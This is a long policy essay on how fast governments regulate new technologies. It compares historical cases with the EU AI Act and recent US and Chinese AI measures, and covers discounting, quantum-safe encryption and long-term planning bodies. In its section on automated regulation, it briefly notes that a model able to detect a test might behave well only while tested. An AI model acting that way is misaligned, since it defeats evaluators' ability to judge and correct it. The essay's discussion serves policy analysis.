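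Boiler explosions were plainly visible, yet governments took a long time to respond to them. Recombinant DNA drew a faster response even though its danger was entirely hypothetical. Visible disasters do help existing proposals pass. The House of Representatives had refused to act on the Senate's steamboat bill until the *Moselle* exploded. Governments act less often on theoretical warnings, although they are now doing so by moving to quantum-safe encryption.

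Cheap substitutes may have made some technologies easier to regulate, but they did not guarantee quick action. Other gases could replace CFCs in most spray cans at little cost, and DuPont expected to sell replacements for other uses. In recombinant DNA experiments, biologists could switch to weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Governments saw no comparable substitute for nuclear weapons. Steamboat owners had an inexpensive remedy for boiler explosions. A Philadelphia panel recommended testing boilers and fitting a locked safety valve in 1817, but federal law did not require both until 1852.

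In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and the pause held until the Asilomar meeting the following February. The researchers had no products on sale and few investors. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in April 1976. A similar request a few years later would have affected businesses that needed to continue such work to survive.

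The quick cases also had an organisation ready to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among the things control requires beyond knowledge. The National Institutes of Health already funded much of the American research on recombinant DNA, so it could attach conditions to its grants. Governments had agreed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985. But Congress lacked clear authority over steamboats on rivers within the states until a Supreme Court ruling in 1824, and had no specialised inspection service until 1852.

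The American response to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, supports this explanation. Doctors identified the danger in late 1961, and the United States passed a much stricter drug law less than a year later. The country already had a drug regulator, which had kept thalidomide off the American market, and a reform bill was already before Congress. Existing organisations do not guarantee a fast response, but having to create one after the harm appears adds to the delay.

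### Asilomar and Montreal as models

Asilomar is a good model of how to respond quickly to a new technology, but it is a poor test of whether self-regulation prevents disasters. Experiments over the next few years suggested that the feared accidents were very unlikely, so weaker rules might have worked as well. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then expanding a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a voluntary pause among academic biologists could not constrain it.

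By Liu's standard, the Asilomar statement did not end the delay, because nobody had to obey it. The 1976 guidelines did more, but applied mainly to federally funded research. Congress considered several bills that would have covered private companies but passed none. This mattered little because companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway and the danger turned out to be small. With a more dangerous technology, a single laboratory that ignored the rules could have caused a catastrophe.

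The Montreal Protocol dealt with a real danger, but luck played a large part. The European Environment Agency calls the discovery of the ozone hole essentially serendipitous, since the researchers who made it were measuring ozone for other reasons. Joe Farman, one of those researchers, wrote that the world seemed to have escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement" (Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*). The damage would also have been far greater if manufacturers had based their refrigerants on bromine, because an atom of bromine destroys dozens of times as much ozone as an atom of chlorine.

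The treaty's design, however, was deliberate. The 1987 version required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little to protect the ozone layer. But it included regular scientific reviews and allowed members to tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all production by 1996. In 1990 they also created a fund to help poorer countries switch, which shortened what Liu would call the distributive lag. One family of replacement gases turned out to warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 members agreed to cut those too. The treaty was close to the kind of decision Collingridge recommended, one that people could correct as they learned more.

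### When delay is useful

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early laws can lock in immature designs, protect established companies and go out of date. Companies with a lot at stake also have more influence over the details of these laws than the public does. Dickinson would rely mostly on general laws about fraud, contracts and negligence, which courts can apply to any technology.

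Steamboats provide some evidence for this view. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, members of the House discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they had almost no reliable information and little time left in the session, so they didn't pass a ban. Langlois and colleagues note that explosions of lower-pressure boilers had injured more people in the years before 1832, and that high-pressure engines later made steam power cheap. If Congress had acted quickly, it might have banned the better technology without making passengers much safer.

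But general law also has limits. The 1838 act made it easier to sue by treating a steamboat explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages. General law would also be weak against a harm like ozone loss, which affects everyone a little and has thousands of contributors.

People who favour early action can cite *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which identified 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a minor or non-existent risk. Irish Environment reports that only 4 were false alarms, including saccharin and the American swine flu scare. In about 30 of the others, the evidence showed a real risk.

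This suggests that critics exaggerate how often regulators act on a false alarm. It offers little evidence about rules that address a real danger badly, or about useful products that nobody developed because the rules were too strict. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly criticises late action, accepts that too much precaution also deprives society of innovations and lines of research.

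The harm done by a mistaken early rule depends largely on how long it lasts. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the speed limits also applied to the first motor cars until it exempted light vehicles from them in 1896. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA were also stricter than they needed to be, but the National Institutes of Health began to relax them within three years.

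## AI capability and AI law since 2021

The European Union began writing the AI Act, a general law on AI, in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The Act is therefore a good test of whether early rules can stay relevant while a technology changes quickly.

### The Act and the models it covers

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed regulating AI systems mainly by their intended use. The proposal would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. It would have added no requirements for most other uses.

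General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. EU governments had begun discussing the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but negotiators did not settle the rules for such models until December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

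The table compares these dates with the scores of leading models on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, and FrontierMath has much harder mathematics problems.

| Date | Stage of the law | MMLU | MATH | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 49% | 7% | – |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | About 90% | 53% | – |
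| August 2024 | Act enters into force | About 90% | 77% | Under 2% |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling | About 25% |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling | 94% (September) |

No single test covers the whole period, because models reached the ceiling of the older ones before the Commission could enforce anything. The change in practical ability was just as large. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier, and that they now produce most of the leading AI developers' code. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

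The EU acted quickly by historical standards. Its duties on general-purpose AI models applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 44 months. Governments took 13 to 24 years to act on boilers, cars, nuclear weapons and CFCs after experts understood the danger. But most of the rise in AI models' FrontierMath scores came in the year between the EU's two dates.

### What went out of date

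The 2021 proposal's reliance on intended use was the first thing to go out of date, about 19 months after publication. The negotiators' solution was a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, and one number in those rules has also aged badly. Developers have to do extra safety testing and report serious incidents if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is:

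training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In December 2024, less than five months after the Act entered into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American models on many tests. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the number that would trigger the presumption. This estimate is based on the 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that V3 uses to process each token (word fragment) and the 14.8 trillion tokens it learned from.

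The Commission can fix this problem without a new law, though, by designating a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk or by changing the threshold.

A harder problem is that the Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. In 2021 an unreleased model could do little harm or good, but a company can now use one to help build its successor. Some of the risks that most worry AI developers would arise before the model is released.

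The rules about particular uses have held up better. Unfair screening does job applicants the same harm whether the employer uses a simple scoring program or a language model. The 2021 proposal also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and required labels on deepfakes, and both rules matter far more now than when the Commission wrote them.

The list of banned uses was sound but incomplete. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites technological and social developments since 2024, including "nudification" apps, as the reason. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

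### The rules that aged best are not yet in force

The same amending law postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. Job applicants rejected by a hiring algorithm will therefore get these protections more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

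According to the European Parliament and Council, the delay happened because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. Technical change was not the official reason. The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

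The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, compared with 39 months for the original Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of changes to the Act. Amending a law seems to be much easier than passing a new one, but legislators can use that speed to delay protections as well as to add them.

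### What European experts expected

Experts surveyed in 2024 partly anticipated these difficulties. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps experts' disagreements rather than seeking consensus. Of the 203 AI policy specialists they invited, 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. The first round, in April and May 2024, received 22 responses. The second received 19, including 12 from people who had also answered the first.

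In the first round, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86 percent considered this undesirable. The same share wanted robust global governance of AI by 2030, but only 28 percent thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability. Thirty-four percent thought the Act's risk-based approach was likely to prove future-proof, 43 percent were neutral and 24 percent thought it unlikely.

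The second round asked what would keep the Act up to date:

| Measure | Rated somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 78% |
| A definition of AI that doesn't depend on particular techniques | 61% |
| A risk-based approach | 61% |
| Developing standards with industry | 55% |
| "Sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision | 50% |

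Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the future of the rules depends less on how cleverly they are drafted than on whether authorities are able and willing to apply them. The 2026 delay supports this, since the missing standards and national bodies were failures of implementation. The delay also suggests that the panel underrated standards, which came second to last in importance but whose absence helped hold up the high-risk rules.

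The panel was small, so in the second round one person's answer moved a result by more than 5 percentage points. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, which probably matters for the finding that 80 percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual method by not showing participants the full first-round results, so the survey shows little about how the experts might have changed their minds after seeing one another's arguments.

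### The United States and China

The United States still has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it legally binding. Two months later there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

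This could change because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. Their leaders want a bill on AI and could pass one after they take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

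China regulated chatbots sooner than the EU did. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Government agencies issued the rules without waiting for a full law. The rules apply mainly to services for the public.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. Technology that is already public is exempt. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Unlike the EU's systemic-risk rules, which cover how developers test models, these controls affect who can obtain them.

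### Slowing the technology

If law can't keep up with AI, governments could slow AI down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could catch up.

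The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader control over the pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

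Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, though the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

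Even an 18-month waiting period would be well short of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and when the EU can start enforcing its rules on such models. It could give evaluators time to test a model, but it wouldn't give legislators time to respond to the findings, so the rules would have to exist already.

The most serious objection to the plan is that it would help the companies proposing it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He argues, VandeHei and Allen report, that large developers can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while businesses that make many small, specialised models can't.

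Sacks is right about the costs. A $5 million assessment would be 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half for one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small developers, and a waiting period for only the most capable models would mainly burden the companies asking for it. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. The more of these a law covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes.

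### Speeding up governance

Governments could instead try to shorten their own delays. They could write laws whose details an agency can update, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's training-compute threshold. They could place evaluators inside AI companies to learn of new abilities before release. Regulators could also use AI, for example to test each new model or search thousands of incident reports for patterns.

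Placing evaluators inside companies would do the most to shorten what Liu calls observational lag, and it no longer depends entirely on new laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and that the White House accord encourages other companies to take similar steps.

Amodei compares these evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that invites an evaluator in can ignore a critical report or end the arrangement. The history of steamboats supports Karpf's argument, since inspections under the weak 1838 act had no measurable effect on explosions.

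Automated regulation has a related weakness. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes automatic checks that would block a model's release if it failed any critical test. The checks could be very fast, but officials would still have to decide what counts as failing, and a model that could detect the test might behave well only while being tested. If regulators used one AI model to judge another, the first might also miss flaws that it shares with the second.

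Adaptive rules are vulnerable to political change because a government that can tighten them quickly can usually loosen them quickly too. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the EU's turn towards deregulation could remove some of the enforcement tools its AI Act needs. The EU could reduce this risk by making it easy to add a newly discovered danger to the rules but requiring a full vote to remove one.

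### Building resilience and waiting for evidence

A government that doubts it can predict AI's harms could prepare society to withstand them and regulate only once it has evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, and waiting is easier if adoption takes decades, as they expect. Resilience measures include fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. Many of these would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

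Liability law can support this approach because companies that must pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than require the government to approve models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU will soon have both regulation and stricter product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026.

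A recent discovery in cryptography shows how resilience can work. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, which should protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so cryptographers can start looking for a remedy before anyone is likely to use it. According to VandeHei and Allen, they were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

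But they had that time because the attack was impractical and the developer disclosed it. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when the first harms are small, visible and reversible. If the first clear evidence were a successful attack on encrypted bank transfers, or an engineered virus already spreading, new rules would come too late for the people harmed. One expert on the Delphi panel similarly warned that markets can settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change once a technology is widespread.

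Liability does little to deter harms on that scale. An AI company could pay far more in damages than a steamboat owner could, but a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, more than any company has. Once the possible damages exceed what a company owns, it has no more to lose from a worse disaster.

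## What the timescales imply for long-run planning

Preparing for a harm before anyone has seen it costs money now, and the benefit may not come for decades. Governments compare costs and benefits from different years by discounting, which gives less weight to later ones. The discount rate they choose can decide whether a project whose benefits take a century to arrive looks worthwhile.

### A million pounds in a hundred years

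The usual formula is:

value today = future benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a yearly discount rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £32,000 today. At 7 percent, which American agencies have long used as one of their standard rates, it is worth about £1,150.

Until this autumn, the Green Book, the British government's manual for assessing public projects, used a headline discount rate of 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a February supplement, builds the rate from three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.5 percentage points, and catastrophes and other unpredictable risks for 1 point. The remaining 2 points are included because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. More than half of the rate therefore depends on a forecast of economic growth.

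Nobody knows what growth will be over the next century. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use lower rates for later years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. Weitzman's method is to average the two present values, not the two rates:

| Years ahead | £1 million at 1% | £1 million at 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
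|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £990,000 | £935,000 | £962,000 | 3.9% |
| 10 | £905,000 | £508,000 | £707,000 | 3.5% |
| 100 | £370,000 | £1,150 | £185,000 | 1.7% |

After a century, nearly all of the average comes from the case with the low rate. Using the middle rate of 4 percent would instead value the benefit at about £19,800, roughly a ninth of that average.

The Green Book has used declining rates since 2003, and many other governments have copied the idea. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lower rates to the Treasury in June. They also proposed a separate schedule for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is in trouble. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the Treasury would cut its headline rate to 3 percent, and the chancellor confirmed this in the Budget. According to the University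 of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. The last two rows of the table show what Freeman and Groom recommended, which the Treasury was free to change:

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of £1 million in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | £32,000 |
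| Green Book, February 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £50,800 |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £77,800 |
| Recommended, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

A sea defence that cost £60,000 now for each £1 million of benefit in year 100 would fail a cost-benefit test under the first two schedules and pass under the others. But the next few decades still matter most for ordinary projects. If a project yields the same benefit every year for a century, about 59 percent of its present value comes from the first 30 years, even at the recommended standard rates.

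For effects more than 50 years away, the February guidance also required a second calculation that left out impatience, because the Stern Review of climate economics had argued on ethical grounds that impatience cannot justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. Under that calculation, £1 million in year 100 is valued at £77,400, almost the same as under the new recommendation. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and show ministers the undiscounted benefits in each period, so that they can discuss fairness separately.

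Discounting works much less well if a technology might change the rate of economic growth. Freeman and Groom assume that consumption per person will grow by 1.5 percent a year, which adds about 1.9 percentage points to the discount rate. If AI raised that growth to 10 percent, the same formula would add 12.5 points. A new railway would then be worth much less today because its users would already be far richer, but protection against a catastrophe that made them poor would be worth at least as much as before. Freeman and Groom explain that the Treasury commissioned the review partly because people had complained that the Green Book was poor at assessing transformational change. They say that no standard rate suits such projects and that officials should model the effects on people's welfare directly. For lock-in, they recommend "real options" methods, which put a value on being able to decide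 later.

### Planning backwards from an uncertain date

Some decisions can't wait until a technology arrives. How to encrypt data is one, because someone can copy encrypted data today, store it and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the problem to an inequality. Action is already late if:

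x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to change the encryption, and z the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

Suppose a clinic must keep its records private for 25 years and needs 5 years to change its systems, and the machine is 15 years away. Then x + y is 30 years, twice z. To be completely safe, the clinic should have started the change fifteen years ago and finished it ten years ago. It still has good reason to start now, since each year sooner it finishes protects another year's new records.

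The difficulty is that nobody knows z, and a forecast for such a machine should probably cover several decades. But planners can turn the inequality round and ask how late the machine must be for a given plan to be safe. The table does this for two deadlines that the US government has set for its own systems:

| Information | Years it must stay secret | Safe with a 2030 deadline if no machine exists before the end of | Safe with a 2035 deadline if no machine exists before the end of |
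|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | 3 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Business plan | 10 | 2040 | 2045 |
| Medical record | 50 | 2080 | 2085 |

For the card number, the planner has to judge how likely it is that a machine will exist by 2033, which is much easier than predicting the year it will arrive. Almost any reasonable forecast means that action on the medical record is already late.

People also tend to underestimate how long it takes to replace a cryptographic method. In 2005, cryptographers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to retire it completely at the end of 2030, 25 years later. The same agency published its first standards for quantum-safe encryption in August 2024.

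Governments have begun to shorten their schedules. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures. The earlier target for the whole government was 2035, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, and national security systems follow a separate timetable. Signatures can reasonably come later because a forger needs a working quantum computer while people still rely on the signature, so collecting signatures early is usually pointless. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation (2026)*, a law firm's summary, says that some contractors also face deadlines. Britain wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035, and the EU's plan has similar dates.

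On the same day, Trump signed a second order to speed up quantum computing, with the aim of building a quantum computer by 2028 (Hale, 2026, *'It's possible to meet these types of timelines'*). That computer would not necessarily be large enough to break encryption. Even so, the US government is now trying to shorten both y and z.

Moving quickly is also risky, because the new encryption methods are less tested than the old ones. The attack on recent encryption standards that Anthropic disclosed in November is impractical, but it shows why organisations should be able to replace their encryption again without rebuilding everything around it. They can also use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

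Governments can also work out when to start on a law by subtracting the time it will take from the date they need it. The EU became able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models 44 months after ChatGPT's release. If a government needs as long and wants enforceable rules by the start of 2032, in case general AI arrives then, it has to begin by May 2028.

### If the transformation takes a century or a decade

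When the pace of AI is uncertain, preparing for a middle date, such as 50 years from now, can be the wrong plan for both a fast transformation and a slow one.

A hypothetical government thinks a transformation has a 90 percent chance of taking a century and a 10 percent chance of taking a decade. It has two decisions to make, with costs and benefits measured in billions of pounds and discounted at 3 percent.

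The government can spend £10 billion now on a system that tests advanced AI and stops dangerous uses. If the transformation is slow, the government can safely wait 20 years to build it, at a cost equivalent to £5.5 billion today. If the transformation is fast, waiting would leave no safeguards in place when they are needed and lead to a loss of £200 billion.

**Infrastructure and education.** For another £10 billion, it can build railways and colleges that yield £1 billion a year from year 11 to year 50. These benefits are worth £17.2 billion today if the transformation is slow. The example assumes they are worth nothing if it is fast, because people will need quite different things by then.

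| Decision | Century (90%) | Decade (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards now | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait 20 years to build them | −5.5 | −200 | −25 |
| Build railways and colleges | +7.2 | −10 | +5.5 |
| Don't build them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government should build both the safeguards and the railways and colleges. Delaying the safeguards does serious harm only if the transformation is fast. That is unlikely, but building them now is still the better choice whenever the chance of a fast transformation is above about 2.3 percent. Nearly all the benefits of railways and colleges come if the transformation is slow, and they remain worthwhile until the chance of a fast one exceeds about 42 percent.

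These thresholds depend on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent only a quarter of the £200 billion loss, the fast scenario has to be about 10 percent likely to justify building them early. At a probability of 0.1 percent, waiting is clearly cheaper even if the safeguards work perfectly.

This year's expert survey implies roughly a 20 percent chance of general AI, on a demanding definition, by the end of 2039, but general AI could still take decades after it arrives to change most of the economy. Putting the chance of a transformation within a decade at 10 percent is therefore a guess, though a figure below 2 percent would be hard to defend.

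Some responses to the fast scenario are also irreversible. A government that gave itself permanent emergency powers over AI might prevent one catastrophe but make another kind of lock-in more likely. The argument for acting early on a small probability is strongest for measures that a later government can undo, such as funding a team of evaluators.

A child who starts school at five this year will leave at eighteen in 2039 and could work until the 2080s. On either timescale, a school can't prepare that child for a particular occupation, but reading, mathematics and practice at learning new things should be useful.

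### Building the capacity to adopt

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economy, and that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. Spreading these technologies requires training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians, as well as a few outstanding scientists.

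Ding compares rival countries in three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding gives more weight to Britain's many skilled mechanics, who could build and adapt machinery, than to its famous inventions. Before the First World War, German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread new methods of making machines across more industries. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them, but the United States had more software engineers and used computers more widely.

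Ding's argument fits the cross-country data, in which poorer countries now get new technologies quickly but use them far less than richer countries do. It also fits the evidence that workers gain more from AI as they become more experienced with it.

Three cases can't separate engineering skills from other advantages, though. The United States also had a huge domestic market, plentiful resources and little wartime damage at home. Ding's theory also explains national power, not safety, and a country could adopt AI faster than all its rivals and still be unable to control it.

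Compressed progress would weaken the theory further. Ding expects diffusion to take decades, which gives a country time to catch up with the one that invented the technology. But a student who began an engineering degree at the start of a ten-year transformation would graduate four years into it. If AI could also do much of an engineer's work, a large engineering workforce would be less of an advantage, and a research lead of a few months might matter a great deal, particularly for weapons. Training is one of the best investments if the transformation is slow, but if it is fast, the most valuable result of that training would probably be a smaller group of officials who already understood the technology.

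### Preparing before a critical period

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued for concentrating on the fast scenario in his 2021 essay series "The Most Important Century". Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he argues that AI could greatly speed up research. He adds that the resulting civilisation could be stable enough to keep the same values for a very long time. If so, choices made this century might matter more than those made in any other. At the time, he put the chance of AI that could transform the world at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

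One objection is that people in many periods have thought their own time was special. If humanity lasts a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries, and without further evidence the chance that any given one is the most important is 1 in 10,000. Before writing about compressed progress with Moorhouse, MacAskill argued similarly that we would need strong evidence to believe we live in the most important century.

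Karnofsky replies that the present is already very unusual. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. He points out that our galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that, so each atom would have to support more than one economy of today's size. Growth at anything like the modern rate can therefore last for only a small part of human history. This is a good argument that we live in an unusual period. But that period could be thousands of years long, so the argument doesn't show that the next few decades are critical. Recent progress in AI is better evidence that they are.

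In the two-scenario example, planners only have to decide whether a fast transformation is more than a few percent likely, not whether this is the most important century.

Planners also have to choose which problems to prepare for early, since they can't prepare for all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest leaving a problem until later if more capable AI will be able to help with it in time. The problems left to work on now are those that will arrive before that help does and those where the chance to act will disappear. For example, an agreement to share power over advanced AI is easier to negotiate while no country or company knows who will lead, because any of them might fall behind and need its protection. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

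The weakness of this approach is that people may prepare for the wrong thing. Karnofsky recognises this and ends his series by calling for "vigilance" rather than a programme of action, because it is often unclear which steps would help. That was reasonable in 2021, but proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies, improve the screening of DNA orders and adopt quantum-safe encryption are now specific enough to fund.

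### Keeping options open

Detailed long-term plans have a poor record, and a Dutch plan to reclaim land from the sea shows how they can go wrong. In 1891 the engineer Cornelis Lely published a plan to close off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, and turn much of it into farmland. The Dutch finished the main dam in 1932 and drained most of the planned area over the next few decades. But in the 1970s they began building a city, Almere, on land meant largely for farming, and they never drained the last section. The government formally gave up on draining it in 2003.

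The dam still protects the country, so the plan succeeded in its main aim. The parts that failed depended on what people would want a century later, such as how much farmland they would need.

The Dutch also had to change their next great plan. After a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government began the Delta Works, a series of dams and barriers along the south-western coast. It planned to close the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a solid dam, but fishermen and environmental groups objected, and in the 1970s it switched to a barrier with gates that close only during storms. The new design cost much more, but it preserved the tides and the fisheries, and engineers can still choose when to close the gates.

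Keeping options open therefore has drawbacks, and commitment is sometimes better, as it was for France's reactor programme. Commitment makes the most sense when a country knows what it needs and gains from building the same thing repeatedly, while flexibility makes the most sense when the need is uncertain.

A government that waits to act on a fast-moving technology may also lose options it had earlier. To keep them open, it may have to spend money now on staff, monitoring or legal powers that it might never use.

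### Two institutions that plan for the long run

The Netherlands now does this through its Delta Programme. Under a law that took effect in 2012, a Delta Commissioner proposes flood and water measures every year, a dedicated fund helps to pay for them, and officials review the main decisions every six years in case the sea rises faster or slower than expected. The country has had no major flood from the sea since 1953, mostly because of the earlier Delta Works and perhaps partly through luck, since severe storms are rare. The Delta Programme itself has kept its budget and legal standing under governments of different parties, even though its main benefits lie decades ahead.

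A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and an independent Future Generations Commissioner advises them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, even though a public inquiry had recommended building it. Howe's opposition may have contributed, but she had no power to block the road, and the first minister cited its cost and environmental damage.

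The Delta Programme is probably more effective than advice alone because it has money and legal duties, although the Dutch also face an unusually clear threat that nearly everyone recognises. Even a powerful institution may not last. In 2008 Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations with considerable powers, but by 2012 a new constitution had ended the office's independence.

Neither the Dutch nor the Welsh institution has had to deal with a danger that changes from month to month. A review every six years suits sea-level rise, but would happen only once or twice during a decade of compressed progress. A similar body for AI would have to revise its plans every few months, and would need the money and legal authority to act on them before a crisis began.
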